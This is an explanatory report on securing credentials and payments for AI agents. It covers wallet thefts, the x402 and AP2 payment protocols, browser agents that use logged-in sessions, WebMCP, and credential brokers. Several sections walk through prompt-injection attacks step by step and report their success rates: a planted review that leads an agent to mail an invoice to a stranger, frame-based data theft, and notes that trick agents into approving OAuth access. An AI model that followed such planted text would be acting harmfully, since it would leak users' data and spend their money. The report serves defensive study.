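The attack probably began with tampered JavaScript packages. In November 2025, a campaign called Sha1-Hulud spread malicious code through packages on npm and stole secrets from many companies' developers. Trust Wallet believes its developers' GitHub secrets were among those stolen, which gave the attacker the extension's source code and an API key for publishing new versions in the Chrome Web Store.

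On 24 December the attacker used this key to submit version 2.68. The upload bypassed Trust Wallet's internal review, and the store released it automatically after its own review. Security Affairs' *Trust Wallet warns users to update Chrome extension after $7M security loss* reports that, according to the security company SlowMist, the code went through every wallet in the extension, decrypted the recovery phrases with the user's password and sent them to the attacker's server.

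Trust Wallet counted 2,520 emptied addresses and losses of about $8.5 million, up from early estimates of $7 million. It released a clean version of the extension, but this could not protect anyone whose recovery phrase had already leaked. Those users had to create new wallets and move whatever money was left. If the extension had leaked access tokens instead, the issuers could have revoked them.

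Trust Wallet offered refunds and received over 5,000 claims, about twice the number of affected addresses. Owners can normally prove they control a wallet by signing a message, but here the thief could sign too. The company had to rely on other evidence and acknowledged that no method could separate victims from impostors with certainty.

### Bybit and the altered transaction

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit suffered a far larger theft on 21 February 2025, although its signers used hardware devices. It lost 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, along with other assets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the total at over $1.4 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts it at about $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to North Korea.

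Bybit kept the money in a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, which released funds only when at least three people signed. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe{Wallet}, which made the contract, and signed them on their devices.

The attackers began by compromising the laptop of a Safe developer. They then hijacked session tokens for Safe's cloud account, which let them bypass multi-factor authentication, according to Safe's statement in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). With this access they changed the JavaScript of Safe's page. The new code worked as follows:

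1. It checked whether a transaction came from Bybit's wallet, and left other customers' transactions alone.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer had prepared.
3. It replaced the transfer with the attackers' transaction and sent that to be signed.
4. The signer approved it, and the signing device returned a valid signature.
5. The code put the original transfer back and attached the new signature to it.

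The attackers' transaction used `delegatecall`, an operation in which one contract runs a second contract's code on the first contract's data. The second contract had a function called `transfer`, which sounded like a payment but overwrote the stored address of the program that Bybit's wallet ran. The transaction itself moved no money, but it made the wallet run the attackers' program instead, and they then emptied the wallet. Two minutes after the transaction went through, they restored clean files to Safe's site, according to the investigators' findings in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

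Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign the transaction. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Zhou admitted he did not check it on the screen of his Ledger, a hardware wallet. But a careful reader might also have missed the change. Rivas and colleagues compared how wallets display the original and altered transactions and found long strings of characters in both. The most important difference was the operation type, which had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had legitimately signed a type 1 transaction in January.

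Requiring three signatures did not help, because all three signers relied on the same web page to see what they were signing. A second page from a different supplier, running on a separate computer, would have given them something to compare it with.

Keeping the recovery phrases in hardware would have stopped the Trust Wallet theft, since the extension would have had nothing to decrypt. At Bybit, the owners made every signature themselves, so the attackers didn't need to copy a key. A defence there had to help the owners see what they were signing or prevent them from signing it.

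### When an agent pays

An agent that can pay adds the risk of prompt injection to this process. Two recent protocols deal with the risk differently.

x402 takes its name from 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". A server replies to a request with a price and an account, and the client signs an authorisation to pay. Under the x402 specification, this authorisation names the amount, the recipient, a time window and a random number that prevents reuse. A service called a facilitator usually checks it and submits the payment to the blockchain. In the specification's example, the payment is worth one US cent and the authorisation lasts 65 seconds. Agents can also use x402 to pay for MCP tools.

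These details stop a recipient from charging twice or charging more than the client signed for. They do not restrict the client, which can sign another payment a second later, and an attacker who controls the client can choose a much longer time window. The specification does not cover budgets. Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement* notes that client software can now limit the total spent and the permitted recipients, but some of these limits run on the same machine as the agent. These local limits can stop a misled model if it has no other way to reach the key, but they offer little protection against malware that has taken over the machine.

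In a variant called "upto", which Cloudflare supports, the client signs a maximum, and the actual charge depends on how much of the service it uses. An agent should count the whole maximum against its budget, because the final amount is not yet known when it signs.

Google contributed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. AP2 is stricter about what the user signs. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every model as a potential attacker. An agent therefore needs mandates, which are signed statements of what it may buy and how it may pay.

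Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the finished order and signs a mandate for those items and that payment. A user who will be away signs an open mandate in advance, with limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the finished order with its private key. The seller and the payment provider then check the order against the limits, using ordinary code instead of a model.

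An open mandate listing the small firm's three regular suppliers would block the payment to the stranger's new account. A misled agent could still order the wrong goods from one of those suppliers if the limits allowed them. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the one in its documentation lasts an hour.

AP2's rule against double spending is weaker. An agent MUST NOT use an open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. But this obligation falls on the agent, which AP2 treats as a possible attacker. Payment providers could enforce the rule, but AP2 says only that they MAY reject overlapping orders, so they are not required to. A firm should ask its provider whether it rejects them.

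AP2 also allows two models for who holds the key that signs for the user. In one, a wallet app or similar program holds a credential from an issuer that the seller trusts. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, which it must publish under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the rules for using AP2 with a related shopping protocol. A mandate signed with the company's key shows only that the company vouches for the user's consent. An intruder who could use that key could create mandates that no user had seen.

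In either model, the program that shows the mandate to the user MUST NOT rely on a language model. This rule addresses the weakness that the attackers exploited at Bybit. By contrast, MetaMask's *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)* describes a wallet that signs for an agent without giving it the private key, but the agent shows the user the amount and recipient. Unless the wallet also displays these details, a misled agent could show one recipient and request a signature for another.

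### Where to keep the key instead

| Where the key is | Can a script in the page or a misled agent copy it? | Can it get a wrong payment signed? |
|---|---|---|
| In the browser, non-extractable | No, though malware on the computer might | Yes, without the owner noticing |
| In a passkey | No | Yes, if the owner approves the prompt |
| In a hardware wallet | No | Yes, if the owner misreads or ignores the screen |
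| Split among several computers | No | Yes, if enough of them accept the request |
| With a remote signer that applies rules | No | Only within the rules |

A passkey is a signing key that replaces a password. The user has to approve each use with a gesture such as a fingerprint scan, which Corbado, a seller of passkey software, points out is essential to the passkey's security. An agent cannot supply this gesture on its own. But an ordinary passkey prompt shows the website's name and not the payment, so a malicious script can wait until the user expects a prompt and then ask them to approve a different payment.

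*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that ties the user's approval to a single operation. The agent proposes a payment, and the user approves it with a passkey or similar device. A separate program called a custodian then uses the secret for that payment alone, and the agent receives only the result. The paper proves six of seven security properties. The other, keeping the secret safe from someone who can read the custodian's memory, requires special hardware. The properties do not cover a compromised user device, so a program that displays a false payment, as Safe's page did, could still defeat the protocol.

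A hardware wallet helps against deceptive signing only if its screen shows the payment in words the owner can understand. Rivas and colleagues conclude that a readable screen can protect a signer even when an attacker controls the laptop, but that the current Ethereum format for readable messages cannot describe one operation nested inside another. They suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract that allowed only ordinary transfers. This is good advice for anyone with needs as simple as Bybit's, because a device can display "send 100 to this account" but cannot easily display a general-purpose command in readable form.

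In a split-key system, several computers each hold a share of the key and produce a signature together without assembling the whole key. A thief has to break into enough of them to collect the shares. Fireblocks' *x402 ecosystem* describes a facilitator that works this way and holds no signing key in its own process, as well as many others that sign with a key the operator manages directly. Splitting the key does not help if every computer accepts the same false request, much as three people did at Bybit.

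A remote signer keeps the key on another machine and checks each request before signing it. Fireblocks' *x402 agent* recommends permitting only expected recipients and types of currency. The agent still holds an API key and a private key for contacting Fireblocks. A thief could copy both, but Fireblocks' machines would apply the same rules to the thief's requests. DFNS's *Process x402 agent payments* describes a similar service with spending limits. Both companies sell what they recommend, but their argument is sound as long as the attacker cannot change the rules. If the firm's owner can edit the list of recipients in the browser where a malicious script is running, the script may be able to edit it too. Changing the rules should therefore require approval on another device.

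Rivas and colleagues suggest that a service checking transactions against fixed rules might have prevented the Bybit theft. The service would have needed the power to withhold a signature, because Bybit's contract accepted a transaction from anyone who had enough signatures, and the attackers submitted their transaction directly.

### Trusting the operator or keeping the key

The main objection to a remote signer is that its customers have to trust the operator, which can refuse a payment, go out of business or apply the rules incorrectly. An intruder who takes over its signing system may also be able to spend many customers' money at once.

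People who favour self-custody reply that owners should keep their own keys and let a program on their own device sign for the agent, so that no outside company can freeze the account or lose the key. 1Password proposes a similar arrangement for agents' logins, in which a separate local program keeps the key in the computer's security chip and the agent has no long-lived key.

Self-custody gives the owner control over who can sign, but the owner still has to trust whoever writes the software. Trust Wallet's users held their own keys and lost them through an update from the official store. Bybit also controlled its own keys, but depended on Safe's web page. Self-custody also leaves the owner responsible for backups, which a small firm may handle worse than a specialist company would.

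One compromise is to split the key between the owner and the operator so that every signature needs both shares. The operator can then block a payment that breaks the rules but cannot spend the money alone. However, the owner needs a recovery plan in case the operator disappears.

The small firm can also reduce the amount at stake by keeping most of its money under a hardware key that the agent cannot use and giving the agent a separate wallet with enough for a week's payments. If the agent's wallet has no credit and cannot draw on the main account, a thief who takes it over can steal only what it contains.

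## What changes when an agent acts in a logged-in browser?

An agent that works inside the user's own browser needs no access token, because the browser attaches the user's session cookies to the agent's requests. The user has nothing to set up, but the agent can do whatever the user can do on every site where the user is logged in. Text on any page the agent reads can influence how it uses that access.

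### Borrowed sessions

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop in which the model reads the current page and picks an action, such as clicking a button, and software performs it in the browser. If the small firm's owner is logged in to the code-hosting service and the agent clicks "Delete repository", the service receives the same request, with the same cookie, as if the owner had clicked.

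`HttpOnly` and device binding do not help here, because the agent uses the cookie in the owner's browser without reading it. Defences against cross-site request forgery also fail, because the agent, as Hossen points out, opens the site's own page and submits its genuine form.

The service's log may therefore show only the owner working on their usual laptop. Site developers have asked for better information. At an August meeting recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), one participant suggested identifying a visitor's agent with something like the user-agent string, which identifies the visitor's browser.

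### A hostile page, an open mailbox and an outgoing message

The same-origin policy, which separates origins in a browser, does not stop a person from copying text between two tabs, since the person has chosen to do so. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that an agent can move data between sites automatically without being a script on either. The agent keeps what it has read in its interaction history and can later type it into a different site.

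Suppose the firm's owner has webmail open in one tab and asks the agent to summarise a supplier's product page in another, where a stranger has posted a review.

1. The agent reads the page. The review states that buyers can claim a discount by sending their latest invoice to an address the stranger controls.
2. The model treats this as part of the task, and the agent switches to the webmail tab.
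3. The browser attaches the owner's session cookie, and the mail service returns the inbox.
4. The agent searches for an invoice and opens it, which puts the text in the model's context.
5. The agent writes a message to the stranger, pastes in the invoice and clicks "Send".

The same-origin policy allows all of this, because no script on the supplier's page touched the mailbox. The mail service would also accept the requests, because the mailbox's owner is allowed to read and send mail. The agent could not have sent mail with an access token that allowed only reading, but a session cookie normally has no such limit.

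*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reported a similar attack in 2025 on a real browser, Comet, made by the AI company Perplexity. A user asked Comet's agent to summarise a public page, and instructions in a comment there led it to read a one-time password from the user's mailbox and post it back to the page. Both researchers worked for Brave, which was developing a rival agent. Brave later found that Perplexity's fixes could be bypassed, according to Willison. The case is now dated, so it is weak evidence about the current Comet.

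### Frames that leak without a second tab

A page can also display part of another site in a frame. Browsers stop the page from reading the frame's contents, but an agent asked to summarise "this page" may read both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and used this behaviour to steal data through ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Their page contained a frame from another site, a form, and instructions to include the frame's contents in any summary and type the summary into the form, which then submitted itself to the attacker.

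The attack works only if the private site lets other sites embed it in a frame, which many sensitive sites forbid, and the browser sends the private site's cookies when it loads that frame. The reverse attack is harder for a site to rule out, because a hostile advertisement in a frame can contain instructions that target the private page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found the preconditions for such attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but did not demonstrate a full attack on those. They conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

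An agent can leak data even when there is no attacker. When Wang and colleagues asked agents in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise a page containing a frame and write the summary into a text box, the agents copied data from the frame into the outer page in every run. They did not leak data this way when they visited two ordinary pages one after the other.

### How often do the attacks work?

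Wang and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks. In each run, the agent first handled private data on one imitation website, such as a bank or pharmacy. It then did a harmless task on another, where the researchers had planted instructions to write that data into the page. They counted an attack as successful only if exactly the requested data appeared. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

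The leak rate depended heavily on the second site. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on pages imitating Google Forms, but in only 12 of 30 on pages imitating GitHub. One likely reason is that filling in a form normally involves entering personal details. Repeatedly rewriting the malicious instructions also made attacks more successful. Against BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 on pages imitating Reddit, handwritten instructions succeeded about 20% of the time on average, compared with about 54% when a second model repeatedly rewrote them.

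Hossen's October 2026 test concerns the consent pages that OAuth depends on. An agent in a test browser had to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was blocking the export and told the reader to use "the default positive option". The agent followed a link and clicked "Approve access" for a program the user had never mentioned. In a second scenario, the user asked for any pending set-up tasks, and a note led the agent to register an outside address that would receive the account's billing events.

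The unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 attack runs, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When the note was harmless, the agents did not request the action in any of 92 runs. Many of the OAuth attacks described earlier need a logged-in person to approve an unfamiliar client, so an agent that approves one on a stranger's suggestion removes their main obstacle. A real service might ask for a password or other confirmation at that point, but Hossen's test service did not.

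Anthropic has published results of attacks on its own models. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card, a developer's report on a new model. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

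| Who reported it | Agent | Attack | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossen | Test browser with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 | A note that leads the agent to approve access or register an address | 73 runs | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Handwritten instructions to copy private data to another site | 150 runs | 66% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface | Prompt injection, without safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
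| VentureBeat | The same | The same | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | Prompt injection | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 in various roles | Gray Swan's prompt injections | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The choice of model probably explains part of the gap between 0% and 100%, since Haiku 4.5 is smaller and older than Opus 5. The attacks also differed, and Hossen's note is harder to recognise because it reads like an ordinary office instruction and contains no command to ignore the user. Hossen did not test Opus 5, and that model's result on the 129 scenarios does not show how it would treat such a note. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. At that rate, an agent that reads hundreds of pages a day for millions of people would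 fail often.

### How a page offers tools through WebMCP

Browser agents spend much of their effort working out what buttons and fields do. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, would let a page describe its functions to the agent directly. Despite the name, it is not a version of MCP. A supplier's page might register a tool like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "order_paper",
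  description: "Order printer paper for the logged-in customer",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { boxes: { type: "integer" } },
    required: ["boxes"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  async execute({ boxes }) {
    return await placeOrder(boxes);
  }
});
```

When the owner asks for four boxes of paper, the agent gets the page's list of tools from the browser, chooses `order_paper` and supplies `{"boxes": 4}`. The browser then runs the tool's `execute` function inside the page, where it can use the page's existing code and the owner's session, and returns the result to the agent. A developer can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by annotating it.

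Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, explains that the page's developer writes only JavaScript functions and the browser translates the tools into MCP's format for the agent. The draft compares such a page to an MCP server. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group calls that comparison misleading, and for security it is, because the two involve different credentials and different decisions about whom to trust:

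| | MCP server | WebMCP tool |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | In a separate program, on the user's computer or a remote machine | In the open web page |
| What proves the right to act | A token, API key or other credential that somebody has set up | The user's existing session at the site |
| Who decides to connect it | The user or an administrator, in advance | Nobody in particular, since any page the user visits can register tools |
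| When the agent can use it | Whenever the server is running | While the page is open |

### What a page's tools can get wrong

*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), written for a W3C discussion, sets out the main risks. Two carry over from MCP. One is tool poisoning, and the other is hostile text in a tool's results, which can appear even when the site is legitimate.

Excessive parameters are a greater danger in a browser, because the agent may know a lot about the user. Huang's example is a shop with a tool called `get_dresses`. A request for size and price is reasonable, but the shop could add age, pregnancy and location, and a helpful agent might fill them in. An ordinary web form can contain the same questions, but the user can see them.

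A tool's name can also mislead by accident. An agent asked only to show the contents of a shopping basket might call `finalizeCart` and complete the purchase by mistake. According to Huang's slides, this is not strictly a security problem, but the user has still spent the money. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the draft's admission that nothing guarantees a tool does what it declares.

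Google (2026) advises sites to label their tools. `untrustedContentHint` indicates that a result may contain text from outsiders, `readOnlyHint` marks tools that change nothing, and `consequentialHint` marks actions such as a bank transfer, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. These labels help a careful agent cooperate with an honest site, but a hostile site can mislabel its tools.

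Google (2026) recommends that agent developers treat every tool as one that changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise. An agent should rely on such a statement only if it has reason to trust the site. Google also suggests using a second model, called a critic, to compare each proposed call with the user's request without seeing the page. The critic could flag an unnecessary mention of a pregnancy in a search for dresses. Google accepts that no model can guarantee safety and combines these measures with fixed limits in ordinary code.

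Giving an agent tools may be more reliable than having it read the page, since it no longer has to guess which button to press. But Google's own guidance shows that tool descriptions and results are both routes for prompt injection, so the claim on Google Chrome Labs' demonstration site, *WebMCP*, that tools are more secure is too broad.

### Asking the user, and what remains undecided

The draft includes a call, `requestUserInteraction()`, that lets a tool pause and ask the user to confirm. Because the site's own code has to make this call, it can protect the firm's owner from an agent that misunderstands an honest shop, but a dishonest shop will leave it out.

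In June 2026 the group behind the draft discussed replacing it with `requestUserInput()`, according to the minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). The proposal has three modes. In "interactive" mode, the user responds on the page itself. In "form" mode, the agent's software shows the questions and returns the answers to the tool. In "url" mode, the user opens a separate address, which would suit passwords and other secrets that should not pass through the agent. The group agreed to specify only the interactive mode for now. Google's guidance still named the older call in September.

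The group also has not settled who should ask for consent. In December 2025 it discussed whether the browser should ask before a tool runs, but the user might then have to answer the same question from both the browser and the agent. Early in 2026, the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group objected that a page needs permission to use the camera but could offer tools without any visible sign.

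WebMCP is a draft from the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, and its specification, *WebMCP*, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. But *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were already putting it into live products. As of 5 November, an unofficial guide, also titled *WebMCP*, listed trials in Chrome and Edge, experimental support in Brave and full support in ChatGPT's desktop application. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) describes a planned trial from version 149 to 156, with general release estimated for version 157.

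Reviews of the proposal lag behind the products. W3C minutes from August record that the architecture and privacy reviewers had not yet delivered their findings and that the threat model was still a draft. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that the Safari team formally opposed the proposal in June. The team would rather improve HTML and its accessibility markup, so that both agents and people who use screen readers benefit.

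*Incubation* (2026), a record of discussions in W3C's Technical Architecture Group (W3C TAG), shows a more basic disagreement. Some members feared that a standard would make unsolved security problems a permanent part of the web. The proposal's editors answered that agents already use websites and mix data between them, so the problems should be fixed in the agent or browser. The mailbox example supports the editors, since the agent there used only ordinary pages and buttons. But their critics are right about the hidden parameters and missing consent, and the draft could address both before browsers release it to all users.

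### The case for sharing a session

WebMCP grew partly out of a problem with authorisation. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group traces the idea to Alex Nahas, an engineer at Amazon. The company had deployed an MCP server with thousands of tools, but few of its internal services supported OAuth 2.1, which MCP called for. Employees were already logged in to those services in their browsers, so Nahas built an extension that let agents use the existing sessions.

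Using a logged-in browser has advantages. The firm has no new tokens to store, lose or revoke. Each site applies its existing access rules, which, after years of use, are usually better tested than a new MCP server's. A server is also less likely to use one customer's stored approval for another, because each request carries its own user's cookie. The user is present and can watch the page change.

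WebMCP's draft excludes agents that run without a person, but the Community Group notes that the mechanism does not enforce this. Even when a person is present, they will often be reading something else in another tab after handing over a ten-minute task.

The main problem is that the agent gets more authority than it needs. An OAuth token can limit an agent to reading issues in one repository for a few hours, while the owner's session at the same service may let it delete the repository, invite a stranger or create new access tokens that outlast the session. The browser's sessions also aren't limited to the task, so an agent asked to compare paper prices can also get into the owner's mailbox.

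Poor attribution makes mistakes harder to repair. After the mailbox theft, the firm would find a message in the "Sent" folder that the owner did not write, but the mail service's log would make it look as if the owner had. The agent's own history might show that the agent wrote it, if the owner still has that history. WebMCP could help slightly, because a site can record that a tool ran. Session sharing is therefore a fair choice for low-risk work on one site while the user watches, but a poor one for payments, account settings or access rights.

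### Limiting what the agent can reach

In a logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's cookies, so it can't access accounts the user is logged in to. This would have stopped the mailbox theft at step 3, because the mail service would have returned a login page. It is probably the best default for research and price comparisons. The agent can still leak anything the user included in the request or anything it has stored from earlier tasks. It may also be able to open internal company pages that are available without a login to every computer on the office network. A logged-out agent also cannot do the jobs people most want a browser agent for, such as answering mail.

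A separate browser profile is less strict. It has its own cookies, and the owner logs in there only to the accounts the agent needs. If a site lets the firm create a second account with fewer rights, the agent can use that one, and the log will record its actions separately from the owner's. A profile does not separate the accounts inside it, though. If the owner logs in to the mailbox for one task and forgets to log out, a hostile page can reach the mailbox during a later task.

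Site allowlists deal with that problem. Google recommends restricting an agent to the origins its current task needs. The product summary needed only the supplier's site, so an allowlist would have stopped the agent from opening the mailbox, even with the owner's cookies. The list has to cover frames as well as tabs. It helps much less when strangers' text and private data share a site, as they do in any mailbox, or when the task needs two sites and one of them is hostile.

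Asking the user to confirm actions covers some of these remaining cases, but approval fatigue makes frequent prompts useless. Wang and colleagues built a more selective version into BrowserOS. The browser labels everything the agent reads with its origin, keeps that label on anything the agent writes from it, and asks the user only when the agent is about to enter the data on a different site. This reduced successful leaks in their benchmark to zero and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%. In daily use, the protection depends on the user refusing unintended transfers, and the prompt can help by showing the data and its destination.

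A warning to the model was less reliable. Hossen added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 consent attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. With the same warning, only 1 in 10 succeeded on a version of the pages that labelled the parties more clearly, so a developer who tested the warning there would have overestimated its effectiveness.

A site can check consequential actions itself, for example by asking for a passkey before it grants access to an account, but the user may still approve without reading. Hossen tested a check that does not rely on the user's attention. Before the agent reads any page, the service receives a list of the exact approvals that the user's task names, such as a particular program and account, and it rejects all others. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service refused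 every one. The service allowed all 73 approvals that users had asked for.

This is similar to fixing an agent's plan in advance, except that the service enforces it. A real service would have to receive the list by a route that no web page can influence, and somebody would have to turn a loosely worded request into exact names. That is easy for "approve access for our accounting program", but "complete any pending set-up tasks" gives an empty list, so the owner would have to approve each new address in person.

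## Where should credentials be kept instead?

An agent can use a credential without holding it if a separate program stores the credential, checks each request and adds the credential before forwarding the request, as a backend does for a web page and a remote signer does for a wallet. The agent can still make a harmful request that the program's rules allow, so the credential's permissions also have to be narrow. Many MCP users have neither protection and keep a long-lived credential in a plain text file.

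### Keys in configuration files

When the small firm's repository server ran on the owner's laptop, the host's settings file probably contained an entry like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "repository": {
      "command": "repository-server",
      "env": { "CODE_HOST_TOKEN": "<long-lived token>" }
    }
  }
}
```

The host starts the server and passes it the token as an environment variable, which is how local servers should receive credentials under the specification. But the token also stays in the file, where any program running under the owner's account can read it. An agent that can run commands can print the token into its own context. If somebody adds the file to a public repository, anyone can copy the token.

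GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, plausibly attributes this to popular set-up guides that tell users to put keys directly into these files. *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) lists Google API keys as the most common valid secrets (19.2%), followed by connection strings for PostgreSQL databases (14%), which usually contain a database's address and password.

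GitGuardian doesn't say how many configuration files it examined, so we can't tell what share of MCP users these figures represent. The count of valid secrets is the more reliable figure, though it may be low because GitGuardian can't test every kind of secret automatically. Pattern searches without such a test make many mistakes. Kraishan checked 42 of the census scanner's warnings about insecure secrets by hand and found that only 16 were right.

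Leaked keys also last a long time. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 10 million web pages that found 1,748 exposed credentials for cloud, payment and other services. Many had been public for months or years.

A key can leak even if it never enters a public file. Skills are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) attributes 73.5% of the credential leaks found in skills to debugging output. A developer prints a variable to see whether a program works, and the agent's software feeds the printed text to the model. From there, the text can reach the conversation history, a log or another tool.

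OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, puts "Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure" first in its *MCP Top 10*, which is still in beta. The entry covers three mistakes: credentials written into code or settings, tokens that last too long, and secrets in the model's memory or in logs. Each needs its own remedy, because moving a key out of a file does not make it expire sooner, and a token that expires in five minutes can still end up in a log.

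### A broker that attaches the key

A credential broker keeps the key in a separate process and adds it to a request after the request has left the agent. With a broker, the agent would read a file from the code-hosting service like this:

1. The agent's code asks for the file and names a stored connection, such as `code-host`. The request contains no token.
2. The broker looks up the connection and checks that the request is going to the code-hosting service's own address.
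3. The broker adds the token and sends the request over its own encrypted connection.
4. The service replies, and the broker passes the reply back to the agent.

The broker has to run on another machine, or at least under another account, because otherwise an agent that can run commands could read the broker's files.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker sold by their own company, Corvic AI. Code in the agent's sandbox could make a logged-in request to GitHub, but it could not find the token in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request it had prepared. Requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive also returned no token, and a request to OpenAI failed because it was not logged in. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

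The researchers ran a small test and did not try some likely attacks, such as redirects, DNS rebinding or a hostile service at the permitted address. A service that repeats the request's headers in an error message could return the token to the agent, so a broker should also remove known secrets from replies. One connection, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address, but no secret leaked.

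*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker, designed for healthcare, that runs beside each agent. An audit had found keys scattered across start-up scripts, settings files and files that every user of the machine could read. According to the paper, an attacker who takes over an agent can now reach the broker's interface but not the keys, and the broker limits the destinations, number and size of requests.

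*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further by giving the agent permissions for particular actions, similar to Hardy's capabilities. For example, the agent might receive the right to read one repository through the broker but be unable to pass that right on. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it.

Large platforms have begun to offer credential brokers. Infisical, which sells one itself, names Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain in *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*. Elsewhere, practice was still improvised in March, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

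### A gateway that can refuse a call

A broker protects the key, and a gateway checks whether each call is allowed. Many products do both. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) describes a gateway that adds tokens and API keys to outgoing MCP calls.

For the payment server, the firm might give its gateway these rules:

```text
caller:      the invoice agent, acting for the owner
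tool:        create_payment
recipients:  the firm's three regular suppliers
limit:       200 dollars a day in total
otherwise:   refuse
```

When a call arrives, the gateway verifies who sent it and checks the tool's name and arguments against the rules. It needs no language model for this, so a persuasive email cannot make it grant an exception. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the destination, the type of operation, the arguments, the volume of data and the user's own rights in the same way.

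A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can also reach the payment server directly, it can bypass the gateway's rules, so the server should accept calls only from the gateway. Local servers are harder to cover because the host starts them and exchanges messages with them inside the computer. A firewall or broker can still control what a local server sends over the network, but not which local files it changes.

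The gateway and the broker can be separate programs. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an informational draft by a single author, separates the decision about a request from the delivery of the credential. The agent receives only a short-lived substitute for the real key. An intruder in the component that makes decisions therefore does not automatically get the stored keys.

### A narrower token at each hop

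A request often passes through several services, and each needs a credential for the next. The specification forbids a server to forward the token it received. With OAuth token exchange, the server can trade it for another:

1. The client calls the hosted repository server with a token for that server, which allows reading and writing.
2. The repository server needs to read one file from the code-hosting service. It sends the client's token to an authorization server and asks for a new one, for the code-hosting service and for reading only.
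3. The authorization server checks which program is asking and what that program may request, then issues the new token.
4. The repository server uses the new token for its call.

An attacker who breaks into the second connection gets a read-only token that works at only one service. The new token can also identify the firm's owner, so the code-hosting service can apply the owner's permissions.

The exchange works directly only if the code-hosting service trusts that authorization server, which is unlikely when different companies run the two. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) proposes an extra step for this case. The first authorization server issues a signed grant, and the code-hosting company's authorization server accepts it and issues its own token.

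Authorization servers don't narrow tokens automatically. If a server's policy is to give each program whatever it asks for, it will issue a broad token at every hop. Somebody has to write down what each service needs, which is usually more work than installing the software.

### One login for a whole company

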